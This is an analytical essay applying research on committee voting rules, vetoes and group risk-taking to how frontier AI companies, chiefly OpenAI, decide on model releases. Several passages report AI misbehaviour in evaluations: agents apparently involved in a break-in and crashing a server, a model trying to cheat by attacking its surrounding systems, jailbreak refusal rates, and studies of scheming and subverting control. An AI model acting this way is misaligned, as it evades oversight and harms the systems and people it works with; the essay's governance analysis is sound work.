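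Whether people vote in turn or simultaneously also matters, although in theory it should not. Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions still hold when jurors vote in turn. But in the paired experiments of *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, participants behaved significantly differently under the two procedures.

### When members can talk first

Real jurors talk before they vote. According to Povilonis (2026), juries in serious criminal cases in 49 states must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. If even one juror disagrees, the jury is hung, and prosecutors can usually try the case again.

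*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds mistrials and discussion to the model. With either addition, jurors can have good reason to vote according to their evidence. The paper's 1997 version also shows that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

The seven-member committee shows why mistrials make such a difference. Suppose that a split vote sends the product to a new panel with fresh evidence, and that this repeats until a panel is unanimous. If everyone votes according to their reading, the panels eventually approve 0.3 per cent of dangerous products and reject 0.006 per cent of safe ones. The drawback is delay, because a decision takes an average of 12 panels for a dangerous product and five for a safe one.

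Coughlan models discussion as a straw poll. Members who want the same things can report their evidence honestly, and everyone then votes using all seven readings. In the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, people revealed much, but not all, of their information in a straw poll.

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed any form of discussion before the vote and let members differ in both information and preferences. They proved that every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In their proof, members use the discussion to settle on a decision and then all vote for it. If a committee of seven needs four, five or six votes to pass a proposal and all seven vote yes, nobody can change the result by switching, so nobody has a reason to. Under unanimity one member can still block the decision, so fewer outcomes are possible.

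Changing the rule from four votes to six could still affect a real committee. Gerardi and Yariv compare the outcomes that are possible under each rule, and a committee might reach a different one of those outcomes when its rule changes. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* explains that the result relies on everyone voting together, including members who dislike the decision and go along only because they cannot stop it. The result does have some experimental support. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, cite work by Goeree and Yariv in which differences between jury rules disappeared once members could deliberate.

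### Who has a reason to lie

A straw poll is useful only if people answer it honestly. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) argue that unanimity gives members less reason to answer honestly than majority rule does. Their example, applied to product approval, is a committee of three in which each member may be cautious or bold. Cautious members want to approve a product only if all three readings are favourable, while bold members want to approve it if at least one is. No member knows which kind the others are.

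A bold member with an unfavourable reading might claim a favourable one. Under unanimity, the lie changes the outcome only if the other two readings are favourable and at least one of the other members is cautious, and in that case the bold member wants approval. If the other readings are unfavourable, the bold member can vote no, so lying cannot leave the member worse off.

Under majority rule the lie can backfire. If the other two members are also bold and have unfavourable readings, they will believe the lie and outvote the liar, and the committee will approve a product that none of them would have wanted if they had known the facts. When readings are right 80 per cent of the time, this risk keeps a bold member honest as long as each colleague has no more than about a 64 per cent chance of being cautious.

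Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that members will share everything they know under unanimity only if they all know they want the same things. They also point out that if members' preferences differ and everyone knows them, no voting rule can guarantee honesty. Asking members to declare their leanings before they present their evidence could therefore make the evidence less reliable.

A demanding rule may still help by making a committee gather more information. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled committees that can vote at any point or keep collecting evidence in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*. Rules that require more agreement led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule made it easier for impatient members to end deliberation early. These results are compatible with those of Austen-Smith and Feddersen, who study whether members share evidence they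 already have. Requiring unanimity may therefore help a committee that is waiting for more test results but hurt one that depends on what each specialist chooses to disclose.

### Experiments that vary the rule

Baillon and colleagues had 156 students in Rotterdam choose between lotteries in three rounds. Everyone worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, some worked alone again, some joined groups of three that decided by majority, and the rest joined groups of three that had to be unanimous. One type of task contained two choices. The first might be between €8 for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of €25 and a 60 per cent chance of €8. The second removed a 60 per cent chance of €8 from both options, leaving a 40 per cent chance of €8 or a 20 per cent chance of €25. The table gives the share of these tasks in which people chose the riskier lottery both times.

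| Second round | First round (alone) | Second round | Third round (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 34% | 42% | 33% |
| Majority | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| Unanimity | 32% | 63% | 30% |

Baillon and colleagues attribute the boldness of the unanimous groups mainly to aggregation, because it vanished when members chose alone again. But they also simulated what these groups would have chosen by following the majority of their members' first-round choices. The simulated groups took the riskier lottery twice in only 32 per cent of tasks, so combining unchanged preferences does not explain the rise to 63 per cent. A better explanation is that some members agreed to a gamble in the group that they would not have taken alone. That is an effect of deliberation, even though it did not last. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only 18 unanimous groups and the difference between their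 choices and the simulated ones was not statistically significant.

Discussion had a more lasting effect when one lottery was better than the other but the reason was hard to see. If a member pointed out the reason, the group was more likely to choose the better lottery, and its members remained more likely to do so when they decided alone again.

If the unanimous groups failed to agree on a choice, it became invalid and earned them nothing, so a cautious member could block a gamble only by giving up the safe payment too. Zhang and Casari's unanimous groups, which were also bolder than individuals, faced a similar penalty. Neither experiment shows what happens when one objection is enough to secure the safe option.

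In *Decision process and preferences over risk under the "endogenous decision rule"* (2021), Morone, Nuzzo and Temerario let groups settle disagreements however they liked. They had 300 students in Bari make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, both alone and in groups of three. Overall, groups and individuals took about the same amount of risk. But groups more often chose whichever lottery paid more on average, which was the safer one in the first four choices and the riskier one in the other six. The Bonn teams had similarly turned down risks that brought no reward.

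Morone and colleagues didn't tell groups how to reach a decision because they think a stated rule influences groups even when the groups don't need it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, groups tried to agree and used a majority vote only if they failed, yet 94.7 per cent of their decisions matched what the majority wanted. This is weak evidence that the fallback rule influenced them, since groups commonly follow their majority anyway. The Bari experiment doesn't show what groups do without a rule either, because nobody recorded how its groups reached their decisions.

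### What a veto is worth

Unanimity gives every member a veto. This favours caution if a product stays off the market when members disagree, but it favours risk if the product stays on sale. Suppose the seven-member committee must be unanimous to withdraw a dangerous product that is already on sale. If each member sees the danger with probability 0.7, the committee withdraws the product only 8 per cent of the time and leaves it on sale the other 92 per cent. The product would have reached the market just as often if any one member could approve it.

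The person who sets the agenda can weaken a veto by choosing what to propose. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse. A veto holder might, for example, want to release a product to 30,000 people, and dislike a release more the further it is from that number. If refusal means no release, the veto holder will accept anything up to 60,000, and a proposer who wants the largest possible release will ask for 60,000. If a trial with 10,000 people would continue after a refusal, the proposer can get at most 50,000.

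Proposers may also be able to resubmit after a refusal. If the seven-member committee judges each submission afresh by majority vote, a dangerous product that can be resubmitted twice has a 33 per cent chance of eventual approval. The repeated panels in the mistrial example were accurate because they stopped only when they agreed, whether on yes or on no. When only refusals lead to another vote, the committee gets repeated chances to approve a dangerous product by mistake.

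How well a veto protects people also depends on how well informed its holder is. A holder who relies entirely on the proposer's test report will make the same mistakes as the proposer. And if Austen-Smith and Feddersen are right, bold colleagues have the most reason to hide bad results from the member who can veto their proposal.

Objecting may also harm the veto holder personally. Morone and colleagues note that members who block a group too freely invite social pressure and damage the group's cohesion. Like the presidents in Kramer's account, who feared for their reputations, a holder who would lose goodwill or career prospects by objecting may let through risks that they privately think the committee should refuse.

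Giving more people a veto does not necessarily solve this problem, because each can hope that somebody else will object. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If the burden of objecting to a proposal is 30 per cent as large as the benefit a member would get from stopping it, a lone veto holder would object. With several such veto holders, in the equilibrium where each objects with the same probability, the chance that nobody objects is 9 per cent with two holders and 25 per cent with seven.

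### Experts who hide their disagreements

Expert committees have a further reason to look unanimous. In a 2007 paper, Bauke Visser and Otto Swank modelled committees whose members want to make good decisions and to appear competent to outsiders. Competent experts judging the same facts should tend to agree, so a public split suggests that at least one member is wrong.

Suppose two experts each have a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Competent experts always judge a product correctly, and the others are right half the time. If the two agree, an outsider should put the chance that each is competent at 60 per cent. If they disagree, it drops to 33 per cent. Both therefore look more competent if they argue in private and announce a single view than if they disagree in public.

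Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes unconventional decisions more attractive. If most products of a certain kind are too dangerous to approve, outsiders will assume that a committee approves one only when all its experts saw something good in it. Approval makes the experts look competent, so they are tempted to approve even when they disagree. Where approval is routine, the same motive favours refusal. Concern for reputation can push a committee toward risk or caution, and a unanimous announcement may conceal an even split. The FDA's advisory committees are less able to hide disagreement because they argue in public and record every vote by name.

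### When any one organisation can act

A committee controls only its own organisation, however cautious its voting rule. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when several well-meaning parties can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each party acts if it judges the step beneficial. Only one needs to act for the step to happen, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic party's estimate. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly mistaken.

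This is the first row of the seven-member table, with organisations in place of members. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous product, and each decides by majority vote in its own committee of seven. Each committee has a 12.6 per cent chance of a false approval, so the chance that at least one company releases the product is 49 per cent if their errors are independent. Requiring five votes instead of four in each committee would reduce that to 14 per cent, close to the 12.6 per cent for a single company deciding by majority. Unlike unanimity, this kind of decision becomes less dangerous when everyone relies on the same evidence, because there are fewer independent chances of error.

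Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each party gives weight to what the others would decide instead of relying on its own judgment alone. The reasoning mirrors Feddersen and Pesendorfer's. Just as a vote under unanimity matters only if everyone else has said yes, a party's decision when any one party can act matters only if everyone else has held back. Suppose one organisation has a favourable reading of a product, while six others, as fallible as the committee members, have declined to release it after unfavourable readings. If half of such products are dangerous, the chance that this one is safe is about 1 in 700.

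That inference fails if the others held back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not having finished their own version or seeing no profit in it. The principle can also suppress actions that ought to happen, such as a lone scientist's warning about a danger that colleagues have wrongly dismissed. And it relies on restraint from the party most convinced that restraint is a mistake. A company's safety committee can veto the company's own release but not a competitor's.

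## Who decides on releasing frontier AI models, and by what rule

At most large AI companies, senior executives make the final decision on whether to release a model, and committees advise them. Much of what outsiders know about this process concerns OpenAI, because it negotiated its restructuring with two state attorneys general and its directors testified in a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

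OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework counts a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

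At OpenAI, staff test each model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI explains in an appendix that its leadership (the chief executive or a designate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's advice doesn't have to reflect a majority. The chief executive or designate then decides on release, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a member cannot stop a release by voting no, staying away or asking for more time.

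Two other provisions affect how much risk OpenAI will accept. The group should try to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so its standard depends partly on what its least careful capable competitor does. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

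OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that the company should need structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

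Under these guidelines, one refusal is enough to stop a training run, but the chief executive alone can approve a model's release unless the board steps in. Training also stops if an alert is ignored, whereas a release can go ahead if the advisory group says nothing.

### A board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest check on its chief executive. In September 2024 the company named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

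The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that it stay there when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The committee can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

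It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Not For Private Gain describes the committee's power as a contractual right of approval, which suggests a release must wait until the committee agrees. But a power to halt releases could mean that releases go ahead unless the committee objects. If four members split evenly, the release might be blocked under the first arrangement and proceed under the second. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

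### The other companies

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a frontier model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The February revision dropped a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, and introduced regular public reports on risk.

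Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The February 2025 version of the company's framework named several internal councils that might review its response when a model reached an alert threshold, but did not specify which body would approve a particular release. In April 2026 the company added another set of capability levels to track.

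Companies revise these documents often, so each row of the table applies only to the version it names.

| Company and document | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (before February 2026) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
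| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Safety staff, who prepare a safety case | The "appropriate" corporate governance body |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers or their delegates |
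| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners" for particular risks | No release committee named |

xAI's framework contained the plainest numerical rules. A model could be deployed if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Such rules are easy for outsiders to check, but a clear threshold can still be a lax one. The other companies rely more on judgment, which can take account of evidence that a test misses but makes it harder to show that a decision broke the rules.

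### Early disputes over who had approved what

The first known disputes involved the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly set up to review new models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

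The second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not recognise that account. The evidence comes from people who were in conflict with Altman, or from documents they collected. If it is accurate, the dispute was about whether the board should review the model, so the board's voting rule would have made no difference.

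### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that OpenAI's current committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter told the court that, besides its two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

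These answers show that the committee reviews at least some models before release and has affected their timing, but not how demanding it is. Two formal requests would be one in four if it had reviewed eight models, but one in 20 if it had reviewed 40. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't much mind. Kolter also chairs the committee he was describing, although he was speaking in court.

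The testimony doesn't reveal which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed before their release. It also gives no example of the committee permanently refusing a release.

### The slowing of Astra

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved decisions that no release vote would have covered. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The campaigners could not determine whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier problems.

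The break-in and a new model called Astra then led OpenAI to slow down. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

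OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI accepted a substantial computing expense to reduce the risk, estimating that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

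OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

OpenAI supported this judgment with test results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

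These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether refusing 85 per cent of requests would also have been good enough. Astra did not refuse 8.5 per cent of requests, but some of those attacks could still fail because the attacker would also face other filters and monitors.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in May that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so. If it had applied that practice strictly to Astra on 7 August, it would have had to stop the smaller training runs too, unless the new safeguards already met the standard. OpenAI could reply that it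 was adding those safeguards as it went. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising them when it should already have had a standard to follow.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development* and *Path to Astra* do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, or name the person who made the decisions. Readers cannot tell whether the advisers wanted a longer pause, a shorter one or none.

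OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and IT之家 reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models amid reports of agents behaving unexpectedly. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards for research, internal use and public release separately. It seems not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

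### Whether the board committee is independent enough

Critics of OpenAI accept that the committee has real powers but doubt that it can use them well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Part-time directors without staff must rely heavily on reports from the company they are supposed to oversee.

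The nonprofit and the company also share most of their directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director whose business relies on OpenAI's products may be reluctant to delay one, but may also have good reason to want it to be safe.

OpenAI has since met one of the critics' demands. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, this meant that two of the 11 directors didn't sit on the company's board. The agreement with California required a second such director by late October, so OpenAI was about six weeks early. The campaigners call this the bare minimum. Two directors can't outvote the other nine, but one or two independent members could matter more on the Safety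 and Security Committee, which is smaller than the full board.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics another argument at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a reasonable answer to a question about research, since the nonprofit doesn't build models, but it poorly describes a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

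A similar dispute concerns the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the team's work has been split up, the advisory group has the same formal powers but might receive worse evidence.

Not For Private Gain also calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and they are available, but in the newer document it says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says it uses the two documents together, the newer one to meet legal requirements and the older one to go further, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework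 for details of how it makes release decisions. That answers the charge that it has abandoned the older rules, but California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document, which contains the weaker promises.

### Votes and dissents that nobody outside has seen

OpenAI has not published votes, minutes or dissenting opinions from its Safety Advisory Group or its Safety and Security Committee. Its competitors do not routinely publish such records either. An FDA adviser who opposes a drug does so publicly and by name, but a member of OpenAI's advisory group could object to every release without the public finding out.

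OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive information. For major releases, it also promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations of dangerous capabilities and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact these to protect safety or intellectual property.

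The promise covers the company's reasons but not the arguments against them. Someone who reads that the company judged its safeguards sufficient cannot tell whether everyone on the advisory group agreed or the chief executive overruled them all.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the board committee has used its authority, what funding and staff it has, and how it learned of the incidents before the break-in. The campaigners also want to see the board resolution that defines the committee's powers. Publishing the dates of past delays and the reasons for them would reveal fewer technical secrets than publishing the test results, and would help outsiders judge whether the committee is a serious check.

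### Assessors inside the building

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine some of the evidence for themselves. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

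The outside evaluators working with OpenAI have narrower assignments than a general review of whether a model should be released. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

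The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing, though not necessarily what it was.

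NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well deter employees from reporting awkward facts.

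OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI's earlier principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is common for security flaws, because early publication could help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own release policy.

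The companies also controlled disclosure in a broader review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. The review was not tied to any release, so METR could examine models that a release committee might not yet have considered.

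### Audits, and proposals for a power to block

Outside assessors investigate and report, but the company decides whether to release the model. The company also decides under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

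The companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could check whether a company consulted its advisory group, passed on the group's objections and recorded its reasons for overruling them. That would reduce the secrecy about release decisions. But an auditor may hesitate to criticise the company that hired it, and a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still accept too much risk.

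Some lawmakers have proposed going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing large models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued violators, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their models to a federal testing programme before release, though the models would not have to pass.

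Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse. A company does not need the Commission's consent before releasing a model, so the Commission has to find a reason to act after the release. The Commission's officials, like OpenAI's part-time directors, would depend heavily on what the company showed them.

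## Whether the evidence on groups applies to AI release committees

Nobody has published a study comparing what the members of a release committee would decide alone with what they decide together. Writers on AI governance have made little use of research on group decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, mentions groupthink in a footnote as a pervasive risk in cohesive teams. Experiments, however, have given little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) discusses membership, majorities and quorums. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee.

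Anyone who thinks release committees accept more risk than their members would alone therefore has to argue from other groups. The argument needs four premises:

1. Members lean toward release before they meet.
2. Discussion strengthens that lean.
3. No rule, outsider or dissenter offsets the effect.
4. The same people, deciding privately, would have been more cautious.

### Whether members lean toward release

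OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's advisory group, and people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster may never apply to work there. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI, responding to the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guesses that many such people refuse to join and that the vast majority of staff do not take the risk of extinction seriously. This is one person's impression of the whole company, and the views on a safety committee may be quite different.

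A company might choose its committee members for their caution. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four: its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and two leaders of its responsible AI work. All four have jobs that involve preventing harm or legal trouble, so the board could well start out leaning against a risky release, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 only half marks for having people who can challenge management.

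Some staff outside the committees are also cautious. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Because the signatories were self-selected, the letter doesn't show what the typical employee thinks, let alone the typical committee member. The first premise is plausible for routine releases but little better than a guess for dangerous ones.

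### Whether discussion strengthens the lean

Mock juries, like-minded citizens and company boards have all moved further in the direction they already leaned. But release committees differ from most of these groups in how formally they work. *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* describes Serge Moscovici and Willem Doise's distinction between "warm" discussions, in which people argue freely and often reach a more extreme consensus, and "cold" ones, in which rules restrain them and they tend to settle near the average of their views. A committee that works through test results and fixed capability tiers seems cold, though an argument among executives the night before a launch may be warm.

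*Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* proposes that groups sometimes argue about a simpler issue instead of the official one, which can increase polarization on one side and suppress it on the other. For example, a committee that has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable might instead debate whether it is safer than the previous model. If all the members think it is, they may grow more confident about releasing it, although nobody has shown that the previous model was safe enough.

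Some evidence suggests that people choose more cautiously together than alone. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 764 people who played a foraging game with nine locations. Locations that paid more also carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. People first played alone and then in pairs, where each partner chose a location and the pair foraged at the midpoint. The bolder partner compromised more, and the average choice fell from 4.94 to 4.85. After an attack, people also accepted more of the blame if they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. An executive who expects to be blamed for a disaster has a similar reason to be cautious, which the theory of diffused responsibility leaves out.

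Group discussion can also leave a bias unchanged. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. One tested whether people accept more risk when a choice is presented in terms of losses. Some participants decided alone, some in groups of equals, and some in groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers, which is roughly how most AI companies decide on releases. Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases that individuals showed. Advisers may therefore fail to correct a chief executive who sees every delay as a loss to a competitor. But the executive would have had the same bias when deciding alone, so this is not evidence that groups accept more risk than individuals.

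### Whether anything offsets the effect

The third premise is false if it means that nothing ever restrains a release, because OpenAI's board committee has formally requested two delays. A more defensible version is that the restraints are too weak to cancel the effect of discussion, but nobody can test that without knowing how large the effect is.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed. Google DeepMind let external reviewers examine its argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers' aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps, which the reviewers attribute to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to the company. Such a review restrains a release only if it arrives before the decision and the decision-maker acts on it.

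Dissenters can also leave. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over safety. A resignation can warn the public, but it also changes who makes the next decision. If the two most cautious members of the five-member committee with thresholds from 50 to 90 per cent resign and nobody replaces them, the threshold for a majority vote falls from 70 to 60 per cent, and the threshold for a unanimous vote falls from 90 to 70.

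### Whether members would have been more cautious alone

The first and fourth premises are in tension. If most members strongly favour a release before they meet, they would have approved it privately as well, and discussion only makes them surer. Discussion can change the outcome only in close cases, where members lean toward release but not quite enough to approve it. Assuming that members are strongly enthusiastic about releasing models therefore undermines the argument's conclusion.

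Reports that employees are afraid of their companies' models are weak support for the fourth premise, because people can fear a technology and still choose to build it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed, has documented AI researchers who carry on with their work even though they think it might kill everyone. Private worry is a poor guide to how members would vote if their own vote settled the matter, which is what the premise needs.

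The alternative to a committee is usually one executive, rather than a private ballot of the committee's members. Groups formed from people with different views tend to make less extreme decisions than individuals, so a committee might accept more risk than its members would individually and still be a safer choice than a chief executive with nobody to consult.

The argument depends on all four premises, and the fourth has the least evidence. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent.

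### Competition, pay and hiring

Companies could release dangerous models even without risky shift or groupthink. *Irresponsible Companies* describes a hypothetical AI company that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world would be no worse for it than bankruptcy. The essay lists ways the company could take the gamble even if almost every employee would rather accept the loss.

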